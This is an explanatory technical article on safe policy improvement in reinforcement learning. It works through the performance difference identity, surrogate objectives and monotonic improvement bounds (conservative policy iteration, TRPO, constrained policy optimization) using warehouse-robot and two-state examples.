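# Safe policy improvement in reinforcement learning: guarantees, constrained updates and changed environments

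## Policies, returns and what a guarantee of improvement says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change in response, and it receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training replaces the policy, often millions of times, with a slightly different one meant to earn more reward, but the procedure itself doesn't ensure that the new policy will. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) write in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that neural-network policies are prone to "performance collapse after bad updates". Safe policy improvement consists of theorems and algorithms that aim to prevent such updates, or at least limit the damage.

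### The decision process, the return and the advantage

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ (the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution $\rho_0$ of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

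The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. $J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ over all the runs the policy could produce, and an update should raise it.

A warehouse robot chooses between a wide aisle and a narrow one on every trip. The wide aisle gives a reward of 1, the narrow one is quicker and gives 2, and both lead back to the same junction. If the robot takes the wide aisle with probability 0.9, it earns 1.1 per trip on average, and with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ its expected return is $1.1/(1-0.9) = 11$.

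Three further quantities describe how good a situation or an action is under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s], \quad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a], \quad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. For the robot, one trip down the narrow aisle followed by the usual policy has an action value of $2 + 0.9 \times 11 = 11.9$, an advantage of $+0.9$. One trip down the wide aisle has an action value of 10.9, an advantage of $-0.1$. The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by the policy's action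 probabilities.

A policy also determines which states the agent sees. The visitation distribution records how often it reaches each one, with later steps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) leaves it out, so its frequencies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This difference matters when comparing constants between papers.

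These pieces fit together in an identity that goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For any two policies,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The gain from switching to $\pi'$ is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states and actions of the new one. Suppose the robot's new policy chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average advantage is $0.6 \times (-0.1) + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.3$ and the gain is ten times that, so the expected return rises from 11 to 14. The robot has only one state, but in general the formula requires averaging over the states that the new policy will visit, and nobody has data on those before the update. Algorithms therefore average over the old policy's states instead, which yields the surrogate objective.

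The actions are easier to correct for. The importance ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

reweights an action sampled from the old policy so that it counts as often as the new policy would choose it. For the robot, the ratio is about 0.67 for the wide aisle and 4 for the narrow one, and the reweighted average over the old policy's trips is again 0.3. Most of that figure comes from the one trip in ten that used the narrow aisle, so an estimate from few trips is noisy.

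### How far apart two policies are

Most of the guarantees require the new policy to stay close to the old one, and so they need a measure of distance. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions:

$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio:

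$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, has no upper limit, and changes when $p$ and $q$ trade places.

For the robot, let $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ be the old policy and $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ the new one. The total variation distance is $\tfrac12(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. The KL divergence from old to new is $0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.226$, and from new to old it is $0.6 \ln 0.667 + 0.4 \ln 4 \approx 0.311$. The second divergence is larger because it gives more weight to the narrow aisle, whose probability quadrupled.

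Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$D_{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.336 with the smaller divergence and 0.394 with the larger, both above the total variation of 0.3. Achiam and colleagues use this form. Schulman and colleagues use the looser $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}$, which would give 0.476 for the smaller divergence. The inequality connects the theorems, which are most naturally stated in total variation, to the algorithms, which limit KL divergence. Once the divergence reaches 2, Pinsker's inequality is vacuous, because it bounds total variation by 1 or more and total variation can never exceed 1.

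### Why exact policy iteration improves, and what breaks it

Policy iteration, the oldest method with a guarantee of improvement, alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation computes $V^\pi$ in every state, which for a known MDP means solving a system with one linear equation per state. Improvement then builds a new policy $\pi'$ that takes the action with the highest $Q^\pi(s,a)$ in each state $s$.

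Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the new policy is at least as good in every state. Consider following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ from then on. This cannot be worse than following $\pi$ throughout, because the first action was the best available given that continuation. The same argument applies at the next state, so two steps of $\pi'$ are at least as good as one, three at least as good as two, and so on. Write $r'$ for the expected rewards under $\pi'$ and $T'$ for its transition probabilities. The chain is then

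$$V^\pi \le r' + \gamma T' V^\pi \le r' + \gamma T'(r' + \gamma T' V^\pi) \le \dots \to V^{\pi'}.$$

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, and each round strictly improves the policy until no state has a better action, so the procedure stops at an optimal policy. The robot reaches its optimal policy in one round. It takes the narrow aisle every time and earns 20.

The proof uses exact values in every state, and in practice the values are estimates. An estimate that ranks the wide aisle above the narrow one would send the robot down the wide aisle every time, and its return would fall from 11 to 10. Kakade and Langford quote the general bound. If the estimated state values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the greedy policy can be worse than the old one by up to

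$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 198, so with an error of 0.05 the bound allows a loss of nearly 10. This is a worst case, and typical losses are smaller, but the bound does not guarantee any gain. A full step to the greedy policy is certain to help only if that policy picks a better action in every state. Schulman and colleagues observe that, with estimation error, the expected advantage of the new policy will usually be negative in some states.

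More cautious updates do not remove the problem. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) point out that policy iteration loses its monotonic improvement even when the value function is a linear combination of features, one of the simplest approximations. They add that the guarantees for conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford's method) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO, the method of Schulman and colleagues) assume accurate values for every state and action. Their remedy changes the evaluation step. Each new value estimate must be at least as high as the last and must satisfy an inequality that keeps it below the policy's true value. The estimates therefore provide a lower bound on the policy's actual return that never decreases, although the return itself can still fall towards that bound.

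The proof also assumes that the improvement step can change the action in one state without changing it in others. This is possible with a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each state. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so an adjustment for one state alters the output in others. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained agents on Atari video games and measured the share of states in which the highest-valued action changed after a single update. For DoubleDQN, a standard agent that learns action values, the share was about 9%, although the update used only 32 recorded transitions. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and their median guess was 1,000.

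Most of that movement seems to have little to do with improvement. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, the best action still switched in about 5% of states per update. This churn persisted when Schaul and colleagues froze the data distribution and when they replaced the moving learning targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply only when they trained a linear function instead of a deep network. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which unintended changes in the values distort the policy, and the resulting unintended policy changes distort the next round of values.

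Churn is not always harmful. In some games, Schaul and colleagues' agents did worse with less churn, because the constant switching had made them try more actions. Their measure is also very sensitive to small changes. When two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny change in those values can switch which action is best, but it would barely change a policy with smooth probabilities. Still, churn means that a designer cannot assume the policy will stay the same in states outside the training batch.

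### Three claims that go by the name "safe"

The word "safe" covers at least three different statements about a new policy, and a policy can satisfy one while failing another.

In work on policy updates, a guarantee of improvement usually means that the new policy's expected return is no lower than the previous policy's, $J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k)$. Schulman and colleagues prove this monotonic improvement for an idealised algorithm with exact advantages.

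Work on fixed data sets compares the new policy with a baseline, the policy already in use. For *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), a policy is safe if it is guaranteed to outperform the baseline, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* asks for performance at least as good as that of the baseline that collected the data. Since the data are a random sample, such a guarantee generally comes with a confidence level:

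$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{baseline}})\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the random draw of the data set. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one data set in twenty may lead to a worse policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) lets the user choose the performance floor as well as $\delta$, so its guarantee is relative to the baseline only if the user sets the floor at the baseline's performance.

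In the third usage, a policy is safe if the expected total of some quantity other than reward, such as collisions, stays within a limit $d$. A cost function $C$ counts this quantity, so the constraint is $J_C(\pi) \le d$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the most popular formulations, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return and the same tools apply to it.

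A policy can be safe by one of these standards and unsafe by another. In the robot example, suppose one trip in twenty through the narrow aisle ends in a collision, and the limit is 0.1 expected collisions, discounted like the reward. The old policy's expected cost is 0.05, and the new policy's is 0.2. The new policy is safe by the standard of expected improvement, since it raises the return from 11 to 14, but it exceeds the cost limit. A policy that always takes the wide aisle has no collisions and so meets the cost limit, but its return of 10 is lower than the old policy's.

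All three statements concern averages over episodes, so none guarantees the outcome of a single episode. A limit of 0.1 collisions per episode allows one collision in every tenth episode, or ten collisions in every hundredth. This remains true when the guarantee holds with high probability. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm keeps expected cost within the limit in every training episode with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. They state that this probability concerns the randomness of learning and of the models that the algorithm samples. Even if learning goes well, an individual run may still exceed the limit. The expected cost cannot be measured directly, so their experiments estimate it from a finite number of test runs.

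The three tests also miss harms that the reward and cost functions leave out. $J$ and $J_C$ are sums of numbers that a designer chose to record. If the robot's quicker route blocks a fire door and no function counts blocked doors, the policy can pass all three tests while blocking the door on every trip.

### Two meanings of "distribution shift"

Policy-induced shift occurs when a new policy leads to new states in an unchanged environment, as when a commuter leaves the main road for a back street and meets crossings and potholes that were not on the old route. Environment shift is a difference between training and evaluation in the transitions, the starting states, the observations or the rewards. For example, ice on the commuter's usual road changes the transitions, because the usual turn of the wheel now sends the car sideways.

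In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that the literature uses "distribution shift" for mismatched trajectories, mismatched visitation distributions, and gaps between training data and later experience. They propose reserving the term for changes in the mechanism that generates the data. Under this definition, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule cause no shift, even though the observations keep changing, but switching to a rule that moves them two cells does. The definition also excludes cases where a learned policy visits states missing from its training data, which is often what work on learning from fixed data means by the term. Their list of mechanisms includes the hardware or numerical precision with which a finished policy runs. This is hard to class as a change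 in either the policy or the environment, because it can alter the policy's actions even when its learned parameters and the environment stay the same.

The difference has a mathematical side. Leaving sensors and rewards aside, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Dividing its probability in the new situation by its probability in the old one gives

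$$\frac{p'(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = \frac{\rho_0'(s_0)}{\rho_0(s_0)} \prod_t w(s_t, a_t)\, u_t.$$

Here $w$ is the importance ratio, and $u_t$ is the corresponding ratio for the environment, which is the probability of the next state under the new transition function $P'$ divided by its probability under the old one, $P$. When only the policy changes, every factor except the importance ratios equals 1, and the designer can compute those ratios because both policies are known. When the environment changes, the correction also requires $\rho_0'$ and $P'$, which data from the old environment do not contain.

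## The surrogate objective and the bound on its error

When only the policy changes, importance ratios can in principle correct old data for the new policy. But in long episodes, their product along a trajectory soon becomes unusable. A ratio of 2 at each of twenty steps multiplies to about a million, so a single trajectory can outweigh all the others. The surrogate objective therefore corrects only for the change in action probabilities, and the policy improvement theorems bound the remaining error.

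### The performance difference identity

Let the agent follow the new policy $\pi'$, and score each of its actions by the old policy's advantage $A^\pi$. The advantage of an action is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$: the immediate reward, plus the value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the state it started from. Adding these scores along a run, with the usual discounting, gives

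$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t - V^\pi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes. The value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same discount, so only $-V^\pi(s_0)$ is left. Now average over all the runs that $\pi'$ could produce. The rewards average to $J(\pi')$. The starting values average to $J(\pi)$, because both policies start from the same distribution of states. Hence

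$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Grouping the terms by state gives the form with the visitation distribution $d^{\pi'}$. Kakade and Langford prove the identity this way, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces the identity back to Howard's 1960 work.

The identity is exact and holds for any two policies. If the new policy's expected advantage is zero or positive in every state, its return is at least as high as the old one's, regardless of how often it visits each state. If the expected advantage is positive in some states and negative in others, whether the return improves depends on how often the new policy visits each state.

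*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a version that averages over the states of one policy and uses the action values of the other, so the gain can also be computed with the roles exchanged, from the old policy's states and the new policy's values. Before an update, an algorithm has the old policy's states and the old policy's values, and neither exact formula uses that combination.

### The surrogate and where it agrees with the truth

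The surrogate objective uses that combination anyway:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Schulman and colleagues add $J(\pi)$ to this expression, so their version estimates the new policy's return instead of its gain. Write $\bar A(s) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) A^\pi(s,a)$ for the new policy's expected advantage in state $s$. Subtracting the surrogate from the true gain leaves

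$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) - L_\pi(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s \big(d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi}(s)\big)\, \bar A(s).$$

The error is a sum over states, where each term multiplies the change in how often the agent visits the state by the new policy's expected advantage there. When $\pi' = \pi$, both factors are zero in every state, because the visit frequencies don't change and a policy's own advantages average to zero. The surrogate and the true gain are then both zero.

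The gradients match at that point too. If the policy depends smoothly on its parameters and an update moves them by a small amount $h$, the visitation frequencies and $\bar A(s)$ both change roughly in proportion to $h$. The error depends on the product of these changes, so it is of order $h^2$ and has zero slope at the old policy. A sufficiently small step that raises the surrogate therefore also raises the return, but as Schulman and colleagues point out, this gives no guidance on how large the step can be.

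### An example with two states

An episode begins in a state with two actions. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 0.9. Going right gives no reward and leads to a second state, where going up ends the episode with a reward of 1 and going down ends it with a reward of 0. There is no discounting.

The old policy goes right with probability 0.1 in the start state and always goes up in the second state. Its expected return is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.91$. In the start state, the advantage is $1 - 0.91 = 0.09$ for going right and $-0.01$ for going left. In the second state, it is 0 for going up and $-1$ for going down.

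The proposed policy always goes right, which is better than going left as long as the agent then goes up. But half the time it then goes down. An exact greedy step would not produce this policy, though a neural network could because it shares parameters across states.

The old policy reaches the second state in one episode out of ten, so the surrogate is

$$0.09 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = +0.04.$$

The new policy reaches the second state in every episode, so the true change is

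$$0.09 + 1 \times (-0.5) = -0.41.$$

The return falls from 0.91 to 0.50, although the surrogate predicted a rise. The exchanged identity gives the same drop of 0.41. Under the new policy, going right is worth 0.5, which is 0.4 less than going left, so moving 0.9 of the probability from left to right loses $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ in the start state. The second state, weighted by its old frequency of 0.1, adds a loss of 0.05.

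If only one of the two changes had been made, the surrogate would have predicted its effect on the return exactly. Going right every time while still going up raises the return by 0.09, and going down half the time while still rarely going right lowers it by 0.05. The surrogate adds these effects to get 0.04. It omits the further $-0.45$ from combining the changes, which arises because the agent reaches a state in an additional 90% of episodes where it now makes a costly mistake half the time.

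A smaller step can still help. Suppose that in each state the agent follows the proposal with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. It then goes right with probability $0.1 + 0.9\alpha$ and, once there, goes down with probability $0.5\alpha$. The true gain is

$$0.09\alpha - (0.1 + 0.9\alpha)(0.5\alpha) = 0.04\alpha - 0.45\alpha^2.$$

The surrogate for the mixture is $0.04\alpha$, the tangent to this curve at the old policy. The gain is positive for $\alpha$ below about 0.089 and reaches its maximum of about 0.0009 near $\alpha = 0.044$.

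The agent has to mix the two policies anew at every step. If it picked one at the start of each episode and kept to it, the gain would be $-0.41\alpha$, a loss for every positive $\alpha$. Mixing at every step helps because an agent that follows the proposal in the start state will usually follow the old policy in the second state and go up.

### Conservative policy iteration: a bound for mixtures

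Kakade and Langford built an algorithm on this kind of mixture, which they call conservative policy iteration. A proposed policy $\pi'$ comes from some approximate search for actions with large advantages. The update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the proposal's expected advantage averaged over the old policy's states, and let $\varepsilon = \max_s |\bar A(s)|$ be its largest expected advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. Their theorem says that for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

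$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The proof tracks whether the agent has drawn an action from the proposal before step $t$. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$ it has not, and its state then has the same distribution as under the old policy, so the surrogate is exact for that step. Otherwise nothing is known about the state, and in the worst case the expected advantage there is $-\varepsilon$ where the surrogate has $+\varepsilon$, an error of $2\varepsilon$. The action at step $t$ comes from the proposal only with probability $\alpha$, which multiplies the error by $\alpha$. Summing over all steps gives the penalty in the theorem.

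For small $\alpha$, the gain term grows like $\alpha$ and the penalty like $\alpha^2$, so whenever $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, a small enough step is certain to improve the return. Kakade and Langford multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, so that all values lie between 0 and the largest reward $R$, and show that a step of $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4R)$ then improves the return by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/(8R)$. Each update adds at least a minimum amount to a return that cannot exceed $R$, so the procedure must stop. They show that with high probability it searches for a proposal at most $72R^2/\epsilon^2$ times, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the search.

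Their algorithm guarantees improvement in the return from a restart distribution chosen by the designer, rather than from the task's real starting states. The agent restarts episodes from this distribution, which ideally covers the states fairly evenly. In their two-state example without such restarts, gradient ascent reduced the frequency of one state from 0.2 to about $10^{-7}$, and the average reward then stayed on a long plateau because the policy had more to learn in that state. An even restart distribution keeps the agent visiting such states. In general, however, they find that not every update can improve both the return from the restart distribution and the return from the real starting states.

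Choosing the step also requires knowledge that a learning agent rarely has. In *Cautious Policy Programming*, Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021) use a later version of the bound that is a downward parabola in the mixing fraction, so the best fraction has a closed formula. The formula contains the largest difference between the two policies in any state and the largest difference in expected advantage between any two states. Finding these differences requires searching the whole set of states and actions. They think this is why the methods descended from conservative policy iteration have only solved small problems. They avoid the search by considering only policies trained with an entropy bonus, for which an earlier result bounds how much consecutive policies can differ.

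### A bound for any two policies

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks. The average of two networks' action probabilities is generally not the output of any one network of the same kind, so the agent would have to store every past proposal. Schulman and colleagues removed the restriction. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and let $\varepsilon = \max_{s,a}|A^\pi(s,a)|$ be the largest advantage of any single action. Their Theorem 1 states that

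$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D^2.$$

Their main proof is a coupling argument, which runs both policies from the same starting state with the same random numbers. If the total variation distance between the policies is at most $D$ in every state, we can arrange the draws so that the two agents choose the same action with probability at least $1-D$ whenever they are in the same state. The theorem then follows from three estimates.

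1. The new policy's expected advantage in any state is at most $2\varepsilon D$ in size. The old policy's advantages average to zero, so $\bar A(s)$ equals the average difference between the advantages of the two coupled actions. That difference is zero when the actions agree, and at most $2\varepsilon$ in the remaining fraction $D$ of cases.
2. Until the agents first disagree, they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error. The probability of a disagreement before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-D)^t$. After one, the expected advantages in the two agents' states can differ by at most $4\varepsilon D$.
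3. Multiplying these and summing over time gives

$$4\varepsilon D \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(1-(1-D)^t\big) = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma D^2}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-D)\big)} \le \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma D^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The square appears because the surrogate is wrong only when the policies disagree at least twice, first in a way that leads to a different state and then again in that state. In the two-state example with mixing fraction $\alpha$, the agent goes right in an additional fraction $0.9\alpha$ of episodes, and in a fraction $0.5\alpha$ of those it then goes down, which lowers the return by 1. The product is exactly the missing $0.45\alpha^2$.

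A second proof by Schulman and colleagues shows the same structure in matrix form. Let $\Delta$ be the change the new policy makes to the matrix of state-to-state probabilities. They expand the return in powers of $\Delta$. The term with one $\Delta$ is the surrogate, and the remainder contains $\Delta$ twice.

The theorem holds for every pair of policies, but its constant is large. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600. The first estimate above also limits the surrogate to at most $2\varepsilon D/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound can certify a gain only if $D$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is about 0.005. The theorem therefore cannot certify an update that moves more than about half a percent of the probability in even one state, however good the update is. The last simplification in the proof is partly responsible, since the threshold would be about 0.01 with the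 sharper denominator.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes the theorem with a 2 in place of the 4, but the coupling proof yields 4. Schulman and colleagues also state a version with the largest KL divergence in place of $D^2$, and they start from this version to develop their algorithm, trust region policy optimization.

### Replacing the maximum by an average

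The largest divergence over all states is hard to measure, since an agent usually doesn't know what all the states are. It can also be very pessimistic if the policies differ greatly in one state that nobody visits. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced the maximum with an average over the states the old policy visits, and Achiam and colleagues made the result the basis of their constrained method. In their notation $\varepsilon^{\pi'} = \max_s |\bar A(s)|$, and the bound is

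$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[\bar A(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon^{\pi'}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\pi' \| \pi)[s]\right].$$

The proof starts from the exact error formula, the sum over states of the change in visitation times $\bar A(s)$. Such a sum is at most the total absolute change in visitation times the largest value of $|\bar A(s)|$. What remains is to bound the change in visitation by the change in the policy:

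$$\sum_s \big|d^{\pi'}(s) - d^\pi(s)\big| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi' \| \pi)[s]\big].$$

*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) gives a finite-horizon version of this step that shows where the shift comes from. Both policies start in the same state. At each step, the distance between their state distributions grows by at most the average total variation distance between their action distributions. The environment's transitions cannot increase this distance because they are the same for both policies. The shift at any step is therefore at most the sum of the policy differences at all earlier steps. Adding these shifts over an episode of $T$ steps produces a factor of $T(T-1)/2$, much as summing over an infinite discounted horizon produces a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

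Schulman and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case. Replacing the average divergence with the maximum $D$, and $\varepsilon^{\pi'}$ with its upper limit of $2\varepsilon D$, gives their penalty, including the factor of 4.

The average divergence can be estimated from samples, because the old policy generated them. But the bound also contains a maximum over states, in $\varepsilon^{\pi'}$. If the old policy in the two-state example went right once in a thousand episodes, the second state would hardly affect the average divergence, but the proposal's expected advantage there would still be $-0.5$ and would still set the constant. A data set could easily contain no visits to that state. Achiam acknowledges that this constant is the one quantity that is difficult to estimate. Using a worst-case value for the constant may make the steps too small, and using a heuristic value may let the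 return fall.

Achiam and colleagues prove a more general bound in which any function of the state can replace $V^\pi$, and they observe that the error vanishes if that function is the new policy's value function. The constant in the penalty therefore reflects how far the old policy's values are from the new policy's. In the example, the second state is worth 1 under the old policy and 0.5 under the proposed one, but the surrogate uses the old value to calculate the benefit of going right.

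Papers in this area use the word "tight" in two ways. Achiam and colleagues mean that both sides of the inequality are zero when the policies are identical. Kakade and Langford make the much stronger claim that in a suitable two-state problem their bound is exact for every $\alpha$, though they do not give the problem. Monotonic improvement requires only the weaker property.

### What the bounds certify in the example

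The theorems above assume discounting over an unlimited future, and the example has two undiscounted steps. Qi and colleagues prove a bound for episodes of at most $T$ undiscounted steps with a reward at the end, which they need for language models:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - 2\xi T(T-1) D^2.$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward an episode can earn and $D$ is again the largest total variation distance in any state. In the example $T = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, so the penalty is $4D^2$. Mixing in a fraction $\alpha$ of the proposal moves $0.9\alpha$ of the probability in the start state and $0.5\alpha$ in the second state, so $D = 0.9\alpha$. The guaranteed gain is

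$$0.04\alpha - 4(0.9\alpha)^2 = 0.04\alpha - 3.24\alpha^2,$$

which is positive only for $\alpha$ below about 0.012. Mixtures between 0.012 and 0.089 do improve the policy, but the bound does not certify them.

Repeating the other proofs for two undiscounted steps gives the following comparison.

| Basis of the estimate | Error term | Gain certified for $\alpha$ below |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | $0.45\alpha^2$ | 0.089 |
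| Average divergence, largest expected advantage | $0.9\alpha^2$ | 0.044 |
| Conservative policy iteration | $\alpha^2$ | 0.040 |
| Largest divergence, largest reward or advantage | $3.24\alpha^2$ | 0.012 |

The bound in the last row is the loosest because it uses the least information. The proposal's expected advantage in the second state is only $-0.5\alpha$, but a bound computed only from $D$ and the largest single advantage must allow for $1.8\alpha$. Such a loose bound leads to very small steps, and the guaranteed gain is largest when $\alpha$ is about 0.006. At that value, the guaranteed improvement is 0.00012 and the actual improvement is 0.00023, while the best mixture would improve on the current policy by about 0.0009. Always going right and always going up would give an improvement of 0.09, but that policy is not a mixture of these two.

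### Why maximizing the bound gives monotonic improvement

Let $M_k(\pi)$ be the surrogate minus the penalty, both computed from the current policy $\pi_k$. The theorems say that $M_k(\pi)$ never exceeds the true gain from switching to $\pi$. At $\pi = \pi_k$ the surrogate and the penalty are both zero, so the lower bound touches the true gain there. Now let the next policy $\pi_{k+1}$ be the one that maximizes $M_k$. Keeping the current policy would have scored zero, so the maximum is at least zero, and

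$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; M_k(\pi_{k+1}) \;\ge\; M_k(\pi_k) = 0.$$

The algorithm then collects new data, computes new advantages and builds a new lower bound around $\pi_{k+1}$. In optimization theory, this is called a minorize-maximize method. The lower bound is the minorizer, a function that lies below the objective and touches it at the current point. Schulman and colleagues place their idealized algorithm in this class, and *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same argument with total variation instead of KL divergence.

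Any policy with $M_k(\pi) \ge 0$ is at least as good as the current one, so the optimizer does not have to find the maximum of $M_k$. An incomplete search only slows progress. The class of policies must contain the current policy but does not have to contain a good one, so the result applies to neural networks, whose achievable policies are hard to describe.

A policy that never changes also satisfies this conclusion, so whether the method makes progress depends on how the penalty behaves near the current policy. A surrogate with a positive slope exceeds a quadratic penalty for small enough steps, but it may never exceed a linear one. Achiam's algorithm has a linear penalty because, to remove the new policy from the constant, it replaces $\varepsilon^{\pi'}$, which shrinks with the step, by the largest advantage $\varepsilon$ of any action, which does not. In each state the penalty is then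 $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance, while the expected advantage is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the same distance. For any discount factor above one half the penalty is larger, so the maximum lies at the current policy and the policy never changes. A practical version has to use a smaller constant than the proof allows.

### The premises of the guarantee

The chain from the identity to monotonic improvement has five premises.

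The two policies must be close in the states the new policy will visit, even if the old policy rarely visited them. In the example, the old policy reaches the second state in a tenth of its episodes, and the new policy reaches it in all of them. The theorem with the largest divergence covers such states by requiring the policies to be close in every state. The version with an average divergence covers them through its constant. An algorithm that uses the average but estimates the constant from the states it happened to see loses this protection.

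The advantages must be accurate. Achiam shows that if an algorithm uses estimates $\hat A$ whose error in state $s$ is at most $c(s)$, the penalty in that state grows by $2c(s)$ times the total variation distance. This extra term is linear in the step size, so a smaller step doesn't remove the problem. If the estimated value of going right in the example is 0.85 instead of 1, going left looks better, and every step towards it raises the estimated surrogate but lowers the true return.

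*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection that the guarantee for conservative updates requires accurate values almost everywhere. This seems too strong for Kakade and Langford's original algorithm. It needs only a small average error in the regression that finds a proposal, and it checks the proposal's advantage separately, with fresh runs from the restart distribution. The objection does apply to methods, common in deep reinforcement learning, that use one learned value function both to choose the update and to judge it. For these methods, Eshwar and colleagues derive a version of the identity that compares the new policy's return with a lower bound on the old policy's return, so a new policy can pass the comparison and still be worse than the old one.

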